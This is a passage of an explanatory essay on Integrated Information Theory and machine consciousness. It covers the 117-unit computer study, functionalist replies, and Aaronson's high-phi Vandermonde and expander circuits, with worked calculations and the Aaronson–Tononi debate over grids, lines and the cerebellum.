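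A machine with 117 binary units has 2¹¹⁷ possible states, or about 1.7 × 10³⁵, and about as many sets of units that might form a complex. That is too many to check one by one. Marshall and colleagues explain that the machine's bottlenecks made shortcuts possible. A machine without bottlenecks would need the full calculation, so the easiest machines to analyse are those with bottlenecks, which are also the most likely to score low.

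The study's calculations cover one computer design and simulated networks of four units. Findlay and colleagues extrapolate from these results to larger computers. Engineers could enlarge the design to simulate a network of any size, and the bottlenecks would remain. Findlay and colleagues infer that a computer could reproduce human behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without reproducing human experience.

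This argument is strong for larger versions of the same design, because neither the bottlenecks nor the one-way connections depend on size. It is weaker for the computers people use, which have many processors exchanging results. Such a machine could have a system phi of zero as a whole and still contain a densely connected part with a high value. The study gives reasons to doubt that conventional designs contain such a part, but it includes no calculation for a commercial chip.

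The study also does not rule out conscious machines. Marshall and colleagues leave open the cases of quantum computers and of neuromorphic computers, whose circuits physically imitate networks of neurons. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with nearly the same causal structure as a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as a person. Someone can therefore reject computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on the computation a system performs, and still accept that a digital machine with suitable hardware could be conscious. People often treat these as one question, but Campero, Shiller and colleagues separate them in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025).

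### Grouping units into larger ones

The competition for the highest system phi also includes "macro units", each made of several smaller units. A macro unit can take several updates of its smaller units to change its state once.

This suggests an objection to the study's conclusion. If we look only at the computer's data registers, once every eight updates, we see four units that exactly follow the table for P, Q, R and S. Phi depends only on the table and the current state, so searching all groupings for the highest phi, as the theory requires, ought to reveal the simulated network inside the computer.

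In reply, the theory's proponents restrict what can count as a unit. Marshall and colleagues require each macro unit to have causal power that is intrinsic, specific, irreducible and definite, with some adjustments because a unit is only part of a complex. The theory therefore searches only those groupings whose members pass this test.

A device much smaller than the 117-unit computer shows what the test rules out. It has two registers, A and B, and two buffers, X and Y. At every update, X copies B and Y copies A. At every second update, a gate opens and A takes the state of X while B takes the state of Y; otherwise, A and B keep their states. If A and B start at 1, 0, they reach 0, 1 after two updates and return to 1, 0 after four. Observed only at every second update, they behave exactly like two units that copy each other. Such a pair of units has a system phi of 2 ibits under the 2023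 formula.

We could try to recover those two units by grouping each register with a buffer. A and X can't form a unit, because X influences A when the gate opens but A never influences X. Cutting influence from A to X therefore loses nothing, which makes the group reducible. Grouping A with Y fails because Y never influences A. Every other way of dividing the four parts into two groups also produces at least one reducible group. If we leave the buffers out, the calculation holds them fixed as background, and neither register influences the other. Under the theory, neither approach recovers the simulated pair, even though the registers follow the right table.

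Another problem with the 117-unit computer is that the simulated units share machinery. A group corresponding to P would need to include whatever computes P's next state. But the multiplexer helps compute the next states of all four simulated units, and it can't belong to four separate groups. The whole computer can't be treated as one unit either, since its system phi is zero. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the groups that do qualify as units don't match the simulated ones, and that the bottlenecks still prevent them from forming a complex with high structure phi.

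### Whether the restriction is justified

Marshall and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that one should not build something irreducible out of reducible components. This argument isn't convincing on its own, since wholes often have properties that their parts lack, as when an arch spans a gap that none of its stones could span.

But not every grouping can count, or even a rock might contain the four-unit network. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that with enough freedom in labelling physical states, one could say that almost any object performs almost any computation.

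Kanai and Ma accept this in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* but propose a different restriction. They allow a grouping of physical states if the current group, together with any input or intervention, determines the next group. Physical processes must also support these transitions, and interventions must change them systematically. Kanai and Ma do not require the parts to be irreducible. In their example, a machine with clocked registers fully realises a two-variable network because setting a register has the same later effects as setting the corresponding variable.

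By this standard, there is a good case that the 117-unit computer realises the network it simulates. Setting P's register at the start of a cycle changes the later states just as setting P would. The match is imperfect, because the next update erases any change made to the register after the buffers have filled. For Kanai and Ma, whether a stored-program computer meets the standard depends on how the hardware and the simulated system are organised.

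They also object that IIT takes a computer's hardware elements as its units, which they regard as a choice made from outside the system. A more natural unit might be a combination of elements, such as a weighted mixture of several signals. The choice of units matters because, for two units that copy each other, relabelling their states in a way that mixed the units was enough to reduce system phi to zero. But Kanai and Ma leave open which units are the right ones, and IIT already allows some combinations, so the dispute is about which combinations should count.

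Kanai and Ma also disagree with IIT about exclusion. They think a system might support experience at more than one level of detail at once, so a simulated brain could be conscious whatever the underlying hardware experiences. They claim only that whether simulated consciousness is possible depends on whether exclusion holds, not that exclusion is wrong.

Removing exclusion would not help a simulated network whose units had already failed the theory's other tests, because exclusion only chooses among candidates that have passed them. It would matter if the rules for units were relaxed as well. If those rules were relaxed but exclusion were kept, the simulated network might still lose to the small complexes, because exclusion compares system phi, and a structure phi of 391.25 doesn't guarantee a high system phi. Removing exclusion also brings back the worry that a single brain contains many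 overlapping minds. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that they don't yet have a rule for choosing the right level of detail.

They do prove that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, two systems with the same organisation have the same conscious properties. They say that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The proof is meant to make critics of simulated consciousness name what the simulation lacks. IIT's proponents can answer that it lacks a set of irreducible units that form an irreducible whole. The question is then why experience should require such a whole.

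Chandaria and colleagues argue, in a different functionalist reply, that the four-unit network and the computer behave the same way but use different algorithms, so they are not equivalent in the sense that matters to computational functionalists. If so, a functionalist could agree that the two would differ in experience without accepting any claim about phi. Findlay and colleagues say their result contrasts sharply with computational functionalism, but on this reading it conflicts only with the view that behaviour alone determines experience.

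Whether the algorithms differ depends on the level of detail. The data registers match the network state for state when sampled every eight updates, but the network has no counterpart to the look-ups in between. A functionalist who uses this reply therefore needs a rule for which level of detail counts.

### Keeping the measure without the verdict

Shanahan criticised Tononi and Koch's view of simulated brains nine years before the computer study. In his thought experiment, a simulation gradually replaces Tononi's brain without his knowledge. The resulting "Twin Tononi" still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. When someone shows him what is in his head, he can doubt the evidence, deny that he is conscious, or accept that simulated brains can be conscious. Shanahan expects him to choose the last, because Tononi and Koch hold that a person can be certain only of their own consciousness.

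A defender of IIT must then say that the twin is wrong about his own consciousness. Shanahan asks how the original Tononi can be any more certain that he is conscious, because functionally equivalent chains of cause and effect lead both men to say the same things. Shanahan adds that phi plays no part in either chain, since nobody claims to be conscious because they have calculated the phi of their brain.

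This last step does not follow, since an integrated complex could help cause someone's words without anyone calculating its phi. The twin's change of mind is not evidence that he is conscious either, because the thought experiment stipulates that he reacts just as Tononi would. But the argument does raise the problem, later emphasized by Herzog and colleagues, that IIT's axioms are based on reports the theory implies we should distrust.

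Shanahan also imagines offering Tononi $10,000 to be tortured while a simulation replaces his brain, with the memory erased before his biological brain takes over again. According to IIT, Tononi would feel nothing, yet Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept. Shanahan may be right, but someone who thought IIT was probably true could still refuse, because even a small chance that the theory is wrong would put them at risk of terrible pain.

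Shanahan proposes keeping the idea of integrated information, that in a conscious brain the whole and its parts influence each other, along with the attempt to measure this influence and test the measure in people. A modified phi might describe a kind of functional organisation that a simulation could share. But he would drop the claim to know in advance, on metaphysical grounds, that a simulated brain has no experience.

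Part of this programme already exists. Marshall and colleagues describe the perturbational complexity index, which researchers calculate from the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. It reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious states in sleep, under anaesthesia and in patients with brain injuries. Doctors can use the index without taking a view on whether simulations are conscious. It couldn't settle that question, because a faithful simulation of the brain, given a simulated pulse, would produce the same index.

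Shanahan suggests waiting until people can observe and interact with machines that have human-level intelligence before deciding whether to treat them as conscious. This avoids relying on a theory that nobody can check in such cases, but it doesn't help when two systems behave alike and differ only inside. Someone could interact with the four-unit network and the computer that simulates it for any length of time, and the only difference they would notice is that the computer takes eight updates for every step of the network.

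## Simple circuits with very high phi

The 117-unit computer suggests that, under IIT, a machine can do complicated things with very little phi. A simple system also seems able to have very high phi. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, published in May 2014, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a system that only multiplies its inputs by a fixed table of numbers. He calculated that a large enough version would have more phi than any plausible estimate for a human brain.

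### Adding up the influence in both directions

Aaronson simplified the formulas that Tononi used before 2014. The system has n units, each holding a value from a finite set, and a rule that turns all the present values into all the next ones. Split the units into two groups, A and B. To measure A's influence on B, keep B's units at their current values, set A's units at random, apply the rule once, and see how unpredictable B's new values are. This unpredictability, measured as entropy (H), is the effective information from A to B:

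EI(A→B) = H(new values of B, with A random and B fixed)

If A doesn't influence B, B's new values are certain and the entropy is zero. If A's randomness turns three binary units of B into independent coin tosses, it is 3 bits. The same measurement from B to A gives a second number, and the score of the split is the sum:

Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

Phi is supposed to be the score of the split at the system's weakest point. Cutting off a single unit always gives a low score, because one binary unit can't send or receive more than one bit. The formula therefore divides each split's score by the number of units on the smaller side and selects the split with the lowest ratio. Phi is that split's score before the division. The 2023 formula for system phi has a similar step, but divides by the number of possible connections.

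### A matrix that mixes everything

In Aaronson's first example, each unit holds a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime. All arithmetic is modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The rule multiplies the list of values by a Vandermonde matrix, V, whose entry in row i and column j is i to the power j − 1. For four units and p = 5, the rows are

(1, 1, 1, 1)
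(1, 2, 4, 3)
(1, 3, 4, 2)
(1, 4, 1, 4)

Each row gives the rule for one unit. The second unit's next value, for example, is x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 3x₄, modulo 5. If the inputs are the coefficients of a polynomial, the outputs are the polynomial's values at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Reed-Solomon codes, which CD and DVD players use to correct errors, rely on the same kind of calculation.

A's influence on B depends only on the block of V in B's rows and A's columns. The rank of that block is the number of independent random values that reach B from A, and each is worth log₂ p bits. If p is large enough compared with n, every block of V has the highest rank its size allows. The influence in each direction is then the size of the smaller group times log₂ p, so

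Φ(A, B) = 2 × min(|A|, |B|) × log₂ p

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of units in the groups. Dividing by the smaller number leaves 2 log₂ p for every possible split.

That is the highest ratio possible, but it leaves phi undefined, because all the splits tie for the lowest ratio and Aaronson found no rule in Tononi's papers for choosing among them. In the four-unit example, cutting off one unit gives 2 log₂ 5, or 4.64 bits, while dividing the units two and two gives 9.29 bits. With n units, phi could be anything from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p.

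(A reader of the post pointed out that a p only slightly above n may be too small. Even in the four-unit example, the first and fourth rows have only 1s in the first and third columns, so that block has rank 1. This does no harm here, because a split never uses a block with the same unit among both its rows and its columns.)

### Repeating the rows

Aaronson removes the tie by weakening the system. His second matrix, W, repeats each row from the first half of V. For n = 4 and p = 5, the rows are (1, 1, 1, 1) twice and (1, 2, 4, 3) twice, so units 1 and 2 always get the same next value, and so do units 3 and 4.

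When the split separates the two pairs and units 1 and 2 are random, units 3 and 4 both become x₁ + 2x₂ plus a constant. Because they are identical, only one random value crosses the split, which is worth log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The same happens in the other direction. If we instead put units 1 and 3 on one side, units 2 and 4 receive x₁ + x₃ and x₁ + 4x₃, each plus a constant. Neither determines the other, so two random values cross.

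| Split | Influence each way | Sum | Units on smaller side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 against 3, 4 | 2.32 bits | 4.64 bits | 2 | 2.32 |
| 1, 3 against 2, 4 | 4.64 bits | 9.29 bits | 2 | 4.64 |
| 1 against 2, 3, 4 | 2.32 bits | 4.64 bits | 1 | 4.64 |

The remaining two-and-two split scores the same as the second line, and the other three ways of cutting off one unit score the same as the third. Only the split between the pairs therefore has the lowest ratio, and phi is 4.64 bits.

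The general proof is short. Let A be the smaller side, containing a fraction c of the units, and count influence in multiples of log₂ p. Each row occurs only twice, so A has at least |A|/2 different rows, and at least that many random values reach it from B. In the other direction, at least |A| or |B|/2 values reach B, whichever is smaller. The ratio is therefore at least

½ + min(1, (1 − c) / 2c)

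This equals 1 when the sides are equal and is more than 1 otherwise. Among equal splits, the lowest ratio comes from keeping every pair together, which is possible when n is a multiple of 4. That split gives

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

or half of all the information the system can hold. Aaronson suggests n = 10¹⁴, which he thinks existing computers could manage. As p must be larger than n, log₂ p is at least 46.5, and phi is more than 2 × 10¹⁵ bits.

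Aaronson calls the change from V to W an "ironic little hack", because it halves the mixing at one split to secure a definite high score. He takes this as a sign that the formula isn't robust. Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, argues that this simplified form of phi may not measure integrated information correctly. If so, a counterexample to the formula might not count against the idea behind it.

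### From a matrix to a sparse circuit

In a later post, *Integrated Information Theory: Virgil Griffith opines* (2014), Aaronson reports Tononi's reply that the Vandermonde matrix itself has no phi, and that only physical circuits that apply it do. An ordinary chip that does the multiplication might score very low, for the same reasons as the 117-unit computer. IIT therefore doesn't imply that a DVD player is more conscious than its owner merely because it uses a Reed-Solomon code. The units of W, by contrast, affect each other directly, and a physical version with 10¹⁴ units would need about 10²⁸ connections.

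Aaronson answers that dense wiring isn't necessary. In low-density parity-check codes, another family of error-correcting codes, each check reads only a few bits and records whether an odd number of them are 1. An XOR gate with two or more inputs can do this. When many of these gates are connected in the pattern of an expander graph, every large group of units can influence every other large group.

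In the version Aaronson uses, the present states of the n units are on the left and the gates that compute their next states are on the right, with a wire from each unit to every gate that reads it. The graph is an expander if, for some fixed ε > 0, any k units on the left connect to at least (1 + ε)k gates on the right, unless k is so large that there aren't that many gates. Three wires per unit are enough, so a circuit of 10¹⁴ units needs only 3 × 10¹⁴ wires. Random wiring will usually produce an expander.

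To see why this gives high scores, let A be a group of k units, no more than half the total, and let B be the rest. The units in A feed at least (1 + ε)k gates, and at most k of those are in A, so at least εk gates in B read something from A. When A's state is random, each of those gates outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Gates that read the same unit may have related outputs. But if every unit feeds three gates and every gate reads three units, a gate shares inputs with at most six others, so at least one in seven of the εk gates can be chosen so that no two share an input. The outputs of these gates are independent, so at least εk/7 bits cross from A to B, and the ratio is at least ε/7 for every split, however large the circuit.

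This still doesn't prove that phi is large. Phi is the undivided score of the split with the lowest ratio, and if that split cuts off only a few units, phi will be only a few bits. Aaronson acknowledges this. He proved that V's splits tie and that W has a phi of (n/2) log₂ p, but for the sparse circuits he wrote only that he felt "safe in asserting" that someone could design one whose lowest-ratio split isn't so lopsided. That seems likely, since the designer can choose the wiring, but his post doesn't contain the design.

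A reader objected that the wires of a large expander might not fit into physical space. Aaronson replied that brains have the same problem, which is why so much of their volume is white matter, the nerve fibers that connect distant regions. If lack of space limits the phi of an artificial expander, it limits the phi of a brain too.

### Feeding the outputs back in

If a circuit multiplies by W only once and has separate units for inputs and outputs, influence runs only one way, and the whole circuit has a phi of zero under the 2014 and 2023 versions of the theory. In an update to the post, Aaronson proposes repeating the multiplication, so that x becomes Wx, then W²x, and so on. The same units then hold the outputs of one step and the inputs of the next, which makes the network recurrent. He expects phi to stay the same, and by his formula it does, because W's influence across a split doesn't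 depend on the current values.

In the four-unit example, the circuit loses information only in the first step. There are 625 possible states, but after one step the first two units agree and so do the last two, which leaves only 25. For instance, (0, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 1, 0) both lead to (0, 0, 0, 0). After that, a state (a, a, b, b) leads to one where the first pair is 2a + 2b and the second is 3a + 2b, and the new values always determine the old ones. The circuit then stays within those 25 states forever, but the formula still counts its influence across all 625. IIT allows this because its calculations also involve hypothetically setting a system into states that it would never reach by itself.

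### The same circuits under later versions

Aaronson's figures don't apply directly to the current theory. A commenter on his post told him that the 2014 version had just dropped the normalisation that his large numbers depend on. Another asked what concepts (the 2014 term for distinctions) the circuits would have. Aaronson said he didn't know, but expected he could adjust his examples without much trouble. He reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014) that Tononi also noted that the calculation used an old formula, but set this aside and accepted that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious.

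We can do the 2023 calculation by hand for V and W if we extend it to units with five values. Suppose the same four units hold V's inputs and outputs. Every unit takes input from every other, so cutting any of a unit's inputs reduces the probability of its next value from 1 to ⅕, a loss of log₂ 5. The ratio of loss to possible connections is lowest when each affected unit loses all three inputs from the others. Cutting off one unit's inputs gives this ratio, and so does isolating all four units from each other. The tie-breaking rule selects the larger loss, 4 log₂ 5. V can also run backwards, so the cause side gives the same number, and system phi is 9.29 ibits. No smaller group of units can have a phi this high, so the whole system is a complex.

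W scores much lower. Every state it can reach could have come from 25 different past states, so each of those has probability 1/25, and the formula multiplies the loss on the cause side by that probability. The system phi of the four units is therefore at most 9.29/25, or 0.37 ibits. With n units the factor is 1/p^(n/2), which is practically zero for a large system. V, whose phi was undefined under the old formula, now gets the highest score possible for its size. The change that gave Aaronson's example a definite phi under the old formula removes nearly all of its phi under the new one.

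But system phi only determines whether V is a complex. Structure phi measures how conscious it is, and V's structure phi is low. Each unit's next value includes a nonzero multiple of every unit's current value, so if any one of those current values is unknown, the next value is equally likely to be anything. A group that leaves out at least one unit therefore has no effect of its own and can't be a distinction. Only the complete set of units can be one, whether there are four or 10¹⁴. For the four units, that distinction contributes at most 9.29 ibits, whereas the six-unit lattice that Albantakis and colleagues analysed has a structure phi in the thousands.

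The 2023 version still implies, as Aaronson concluded, that a device that only evaluates polynomials is a single conscious subject, at least if its units never make errors and we ignore the 2026 cap, which reduces phi to zero for every error-free network. His further conclusion, that such a device could be vastly more conscious than a person, doesn't follow for V. It might follow for a sparse circuit, where three units are enough to fix the next state of a fourth and smaller groups can have effects of their own, but that would need a separate calculation.

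### The Pretty-Hard Problem

These numbers count against IIT only if such circuits are unconscious, or at least much less conscious than people. Aaronson defends this premise by distinguishing two problems. The first is Chalmers's "hard problem" of explaining why any physical process comes with experience, which Aaronson thinks no scientific theory could solve. The second, which he calls the Pretty-Hard Problem, is to find a reasonably short rule for determining from a system's physical organisation whether it is conscious. He regards IIT as a serious attempt to solve the second problem.

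Nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness independently of a theory, so Aaronson thinks the only way to test a proposed rule is to check whether it gives the right answers in clear cases. People who are awake are conscious, dogs are probably conscious to a lesser degree, and rocks are not. He wouldn't mind if a thermostat had a tiny amount of phi, but he objects to a rule that rates an error-correcting circuit as far more conscious than a human being.

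In the follow-up post, Aaronson compares this to calibrating a thermometer. If a new instrument reads boiling water as colder than ice, we conclude that it doesn't measure temperature, because part of what we mean by heat is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. If an instrument gets such cases right, we can accept surprising results from it about other cases, which for consciousness would be fetuses, coma patients, fish and possible AIs.

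A reader named Adam pointed out that we can feel the heat of many different things, but each of us observes consciousness in only one. He imagined people who could feel heat only in an electric kettle. They would correctly guess that other appliances with a plug and a switch could be hot, but would wrongly be sure that a frying pan couldn't. Aaronson answered that heat should be compared to the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence, which we do find in many things. This preserves the comparison but assumes that the signs are reliable, and IIT denies that behaviour is a reliable sign of consciousness.

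Chalmers commented on the first post. He liked the problem but thought it combined several. He distinguished constructing a theory that matches our intuitions about which systems are conscious from constructing one that is true. He also separated the question of which systems are conscious from the larger question of what each system experiences. He took IIT as an attempt at a true theory, though only a partial one, because a degree of consciousness doesn't distinguish seeing from hearing. Aaronson's circuits show that IIT matches our intuitions badly. Whether this makes it false depends on the other evidence, and Chalmers mentioned introspection and the simplicity of a theory's principles. He said the example gave him "some pause".

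Aaronson replied that if the thousand wisest people in the world assured him that a bag of potato chips was more conscious than he was, he would conclude that they were using the word "conscious" for something else. He asked what could persuade him otherwise. Another commenter, Peli Grietzer, suggested that a simple theory might do so if it let one derive the experience that goes with each pattern of brain activity, such as smelling roses, and also assigned experiences to potato chips. Aaronson agreed that this would be evidence, though he thought such a theory close to impossible.

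This concession means that clear cases are not the only test. IIT claims to offer such a derivation, in which the distinctions and relations inside a complex determine what it experiences. If researchers used it to correctly predict in detail what people would see or smell, it would be reasonable to take its claims about circuits more seriously. At present they can't calculate these structures for a brain, so there is little to weigh against the intuition that a polynomial evaluator feels nothing.

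Some people have drawn the more limited conclusion that high phi is at most necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. Virgil Griffith, who had recently finished a doctorate under Koch, agreed with Aaronson on this. Cerullo, in *The Problem with Phi* (2015), makes the same point and suggests that IIT describes "protoconsciousness" instead. The circuits would then need not be conscious, but IIT would have to give up the claim that experience is identical to integrated information, and something else would have to explain why a brain is conscious and an expander is not.

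One possible response is to add a condition to phi. A commenter proposed counting only integration that develops as a system interacts with its surroundings. Aaronson replied that he could design a circuit that starts with local connections and rewires itself at random until it becomes an expander. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson (2019) generalises that any theory on which enough interconnection suffices for consciousness is bound to fail. This is a fair prediction for measures of wiring alone, because a designer can always maximise them without making the system do anything interesting. It doesn't apply to theories that also require particular abilities.

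### Inserting the device into another machine

Doerig and colleagues also use such circuits as a high-phi device that they insert into a feedforward network. They suggest using Vandermonde matrices, expander graphs, grids of XOR gates or large random networks. The device applies a function g to the signal, and the next few layers apply the inverse of g to restore it. Because the device can be any size, they conclude that networks with the same behaviour can have any amount of phi.

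The layers after the device can restore the signal only if g never turns two different signals into the same one. Doerig and colleagues rely on Vandermonde matrices having inverses. V has one, but its phi was undefined in Aaronson's calculation. He proved a value of phi for W, which has no inverse. If (0, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 1, 0) both come out as zeros, no later layer can recover which one went in.

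This is easy to repair by adding the signal to the device's state. If s is the device's present state and u is the incoming signal, the next state is Ws + u. Later layers keep a copy of s for one step, calculate Ws, and subtract it from the new state, which leaves u. For example, if the device is in state (1, 0, 0, 0), then Ws is (1, 1, 1, 1). A signal of (3, 0, 2, 4) makes the next state (4, 1, 3, 0) modulo 5, and subtracting (1, 1, 1, 1) recovers the signal. W doesn't need to be invertible, and the device's phi under Aaronson's formula stays at 4.64 bits, since a fixed input only adds a constant to each unit.

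The network that smells ham while reporting a cat uses the same method. But a device that passes on the signal must be in different states for different pictures, and under IIT a complex's experience depends on its state. So the smell of ham might accompany a picture of a cat but be replaced by a different experience when the picture is of a house. The smell would stay constant only if the signal bypassed the device, which would then contribute nothing to the network.

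### Whose report it is

Exclusion creates a more serious difficulty. Doerig and colleagues say that the modified network has exactly the phi of its device, because the feedforward parts add nothing. But under the 2014 and 2023 versions of the theory, the network as a whole has a phi of zero, since signals enter the device from one side and leave by the other without returning, and the complex is the device alone. The construction shows that a machine with any behaviour can contain a conscious part with any phi, and that the machine's reports need not be that part's reports.

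Suppose a clerk encrypts every message and the next office decrypts it. The clerk may be smelling ham while passing on a message about a cat. Nobody would treat the message as the clerk's description of the smell, or conclude that smells are unrelated to what people say about them. A defender of IIT can say the same about the device, so the ham example is less damaging than it first appears.

But according to IIT, a person's mouth isn't part of the conscious complex either. The cortex sends signals to the muscles that produce the words, so the theory needs some account of what makes those words the complex's own report. One answer is that we could get the same outcome by removing the clerk and forwarding the messages unciphered, but not by removing the complex from a person's brain and connecting what remains.

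Doerig and colleagues have a second construction that avoids this answer. In reservoir computing, signals disturb a fixed recurrent network, the reservoir, and a trained feedforward network reads the output from the resulting activity. They propose using a high-phi device as the reservoir. The report would then depend on the device's activity, so removing the device would mean replacing what it does. They cite results showing that a large enough reservoir with rich enough dynamics can serve for any function. However, those results normally assume that the effects of old inputs fade, and in a device built from V they never do, because each state can be traced back to the one before. So this version of the argument, which exclusion doesn't answer, needs a different device from the one whose phi is easiest to calculate.

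## The square grid and the straight line

Aaronson chose an expander, whose wiring mixes signals as thoroughly as possible. Tononi answered him within about a week in a 14-page essay, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)*. Aaronson reports that Tononi accepted that the expander would be conscious and added that a flat square grid of XOR gates would be too.

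Aaronson then pointed out that the same gates in a straight line have very little phi, however many there are, which Tononi hadn't mentioned. The theory therefore seems to imply that going from one dimension to two is enough to produce a mind.

### How phi grows with the number of gates

Suppose XOR gates are arranged in a row and each reads the gates on either side of it. If the row is split in the middle and the left half is random, only one gate in the right half reads from the left half, so one bit crosses the split. One bit also crosses the other way, so the split scores 2 bits. Aaronson's formula selects the split with the lowest score per gate on the smaller side. Every split scores at least 2 bits, so the formula selects the middle one, and phi is 2 bits however long the row is.

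A square grid of n gates has √n gates along each side. Splitting it down the middle separates √n pairs of neighbours, so √n bits cross each way and phi is about 2√n. In an expander, phi can grow in proportion to n.

| Number of gates | Line | Square grid | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 bits | about 20 bits | up to 100 bits |
| 10,000 | 2 bits | about 200 bits | up to 10,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 2 bits | about 2,000 bits | up to 1,000,000 bits |

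A grid can match any expander, but it needs roughly the square of the expander's number of gates. As a grid grows, its phi shrinks toward zero as a share of the information it can hold, from 2 percent with 10,000 gates to 0.2 percent with a million.

The 2023 formula treats the line similarly. A row with an even number of error-free XOR gates has a system phi of 2 ibits, again because so little crosses the middle. But any two neighbours in the row also score 2 ibits, since they pass their states back and forth while the other gates are held fixed. Overlapping sets with equal scores exclude each other, so a row of more than two gates contains no complex. In a grid, a larger piece can outscore its parts because its weakest cut gets longer as the grid gets wider.

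Tononi's grid has a different problem under the 2023 formula if its gates read only their immediate neighbours. If every gate along one diagonal of the square is ON and the rest are OFF, each gate beside the diagonal reads exactly two ON gates and outputs 0, so the whole grid is OFF one step later. An all-OFF grid also stays OFF, so both states lead to the same one. A square with 100 gates per side has 2¹⁰⁰ possible pasts for every state it can reach, which reduces its system phi to almost zero, just as merging states did for Aaronson's matrix W. Grids with other rules avoid this reduction, but Tononi's 2014 verdict doesn't automatically carry over to the current theory.

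### Common sense and the axioms

In his essay, Tononi objects to Aaronson's reliance on common sense. He argues that a theory of consciousness should be judged by facts rather than by what seems obvious, since people found it obvious for millennia that the Sun went round the Earth.

Aaronson agrees that facts outrank intuitions but asks what the facts are when people haven't yet agreed on what "consciousness" means. He compares defining consciousness to defining a continuous function, roughly one whose graph has no breaks. Mathematicians have an exact definition, and some of its consequences are surprising. But if someone proposed a new definition on which x² had breaks at 17.5 and 42, while the function that rounds every number down to a whole number had none, people would conclude that the definition had failed to capture what they meant by the word, not that it had revealed a discovery.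 Aaronson treats the unconsciousness of a wall or an error-correcting code like the continuity of x², as something a definition has to get right.

The comparison works if people learn what "consciousness" means from a list of clear cases. If each person learns it only from their own experience, as Adam's electric kettle comparison suggests, Aaronson needs another reason to be confident about grids.

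Tononi also argues that one can start from the theory's axioms instead of testing it on clear cases. Aaronson replies that he doesn't fully understand the requirements Tononi draws from the axioms, is less sure of them than he is that his toaster is unconscious, and can't see how they lead to phi in particular. For example, he asks why the formula considered only splits into two parts. He adds that Tononi wouldn't have needed to keep revising the formula if the requirements determined it.

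Griffith, Koch's former student, partly defended the theory when he wrote to Aaronson, but agreed "110%" that the missing derivation was a flaw. Later versions of the theory consider splits into more than two parts. This answers Aaronson's question about the formula but supports his suspicion that the axioms had not settled the matter.

### The cerebellum

Tononi's third argument is that IIT explains uncontroversial facts about the brain. For example, removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness, even though it has more than four times as many neurons as the cortex. IIT explains this by the cerebellum's modular wiring.

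Aaronson finds this ironic and asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum isn't conscious. It might have a rich experience of its own, separate from the cortex's, which surgery destroys without the patient knowing. Dreamless sleep might involve experiences that nobody remembers. These ideas seem absurd, but Tononi had just told Aaronson not to dismiss the conscious grid just for seeming absurd. Aaronson says he would be "a million times more inclined" to think the cerebellum conscious than the grid, because neuroscientists might still discover some hidden intelligence in the cerebellum.

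A reader named Matt responded to this problem by arguing that IIT is supposed to identify the borders of a conscious system, and that we have direct evidence that the cerebellum lies outside the system that talks to us, since people without one still report much the same experiences. He treated whether the cerebellum has a separate, trapped consciousness as a different question. Aaronson replied that the cerebellum's low phi counts in favour of IIT only if the fact that it isn't the seat of *our* consciousness suggests that it isn't the seat of any.

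Matt's argument is the stronger one. A theory that correctly places the borders of the person who is reporting has passed a test, even if something outside those borders also has experiences. But Tononi needs more than that. Passing this test gives no evidence that the cerebellum itself is unconscious, and so no evidence that the theory can tell conscious systems from unconscious ones when nobody is there to report, as with the grid. If Tononi wants to use the cerebellum to confirm the theory's classifications of such systems, Aaronson's charge that he trusts intuition only when it suits the theory is fair.

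According to Aaronson, Griffith suggested two replies for IIT's supporters, both of which appeal to the axioms. Neither reply helps, because Aaronson was asking whether we may check the axioms themselves against what we already believed.

### A wall and a rope

Tononi's remaining argument gave the essay its title. He writes that the experience of looking at a blank wall is far from empty, because we are aware of many locations, their left-right order, and the distances between them, without having to work this out. He argues that something physical must account for these relations, and that a grid of connected units has the right causal structure to do this, whether its units are on or off.

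Aaronson first took this to mean that a wall might be conscious because seeing one is a rich experience, and replied that being able to smell a rose doesn't mean the rose can smell you. After Griffith protested that Tononi would never argue anything so silly, Aaronson apologised and said he didn't know what else the passage could mean. A reader named Will had already suggested a better interpretation: several brain areas that seem to be involved in our experience are laid out roughly like two-dimensional grids, so perhaps other such grids have experiences too.

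Another reader questioned the description of the experience. They suggested that the relations between points on the wall may not all be present in the experience, and that we may work them out only when we attend to them. People who see an image for a fraction of a second can report little about it, but they can report more when they see it for longer. The reader took this as evidence that much of the structure takes time to compute.

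Aaronson's strongest reply is that looking at a rope is also a structured experience, in which some points lie to the left of others and some lie between two others. If the felt structure of seeing a wall is evidence that a grid is conscious, the felt structure of seeing a rope should be evidence that a line is conscious. He knows that under IIT the line isn't integrated enough, but that judgment comes from phi, not from how anything looks. When a reader noted that a grid has vastly more paths between two points than a line has, Aaronson replied that one and two dimensions differ in many mathematical ways, and that anyone who thinks one of these differences matters to consciousness needs to give a strong argument for it.

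### Selective panpsychism

Griffith tried to make the conscious grid easier to accept by comparing it to temperature. Lord Kelvin's contemporaries would have been surprised to learn that even the coldest thing they had ever touched contained a good deal of heat. Perhaps things that seem to have no consciousness likewise have a little.

Aaronson replied that he objected to "seemingly arbitrary and selective panpsychism", and had never objected to panpsychism as such. He could accept a theory that gave a grid some consciousness. But by his calculation, IIT assigns far more consciousness to a large enough grid than to a human brain, and none to a line of the same gates. He compared this to a theory of temperature in which an ice cube is hotter than the Sun while a popsicle is colder than the Sun, because the ice cube "integrates heat" and the popsicle doesn't.

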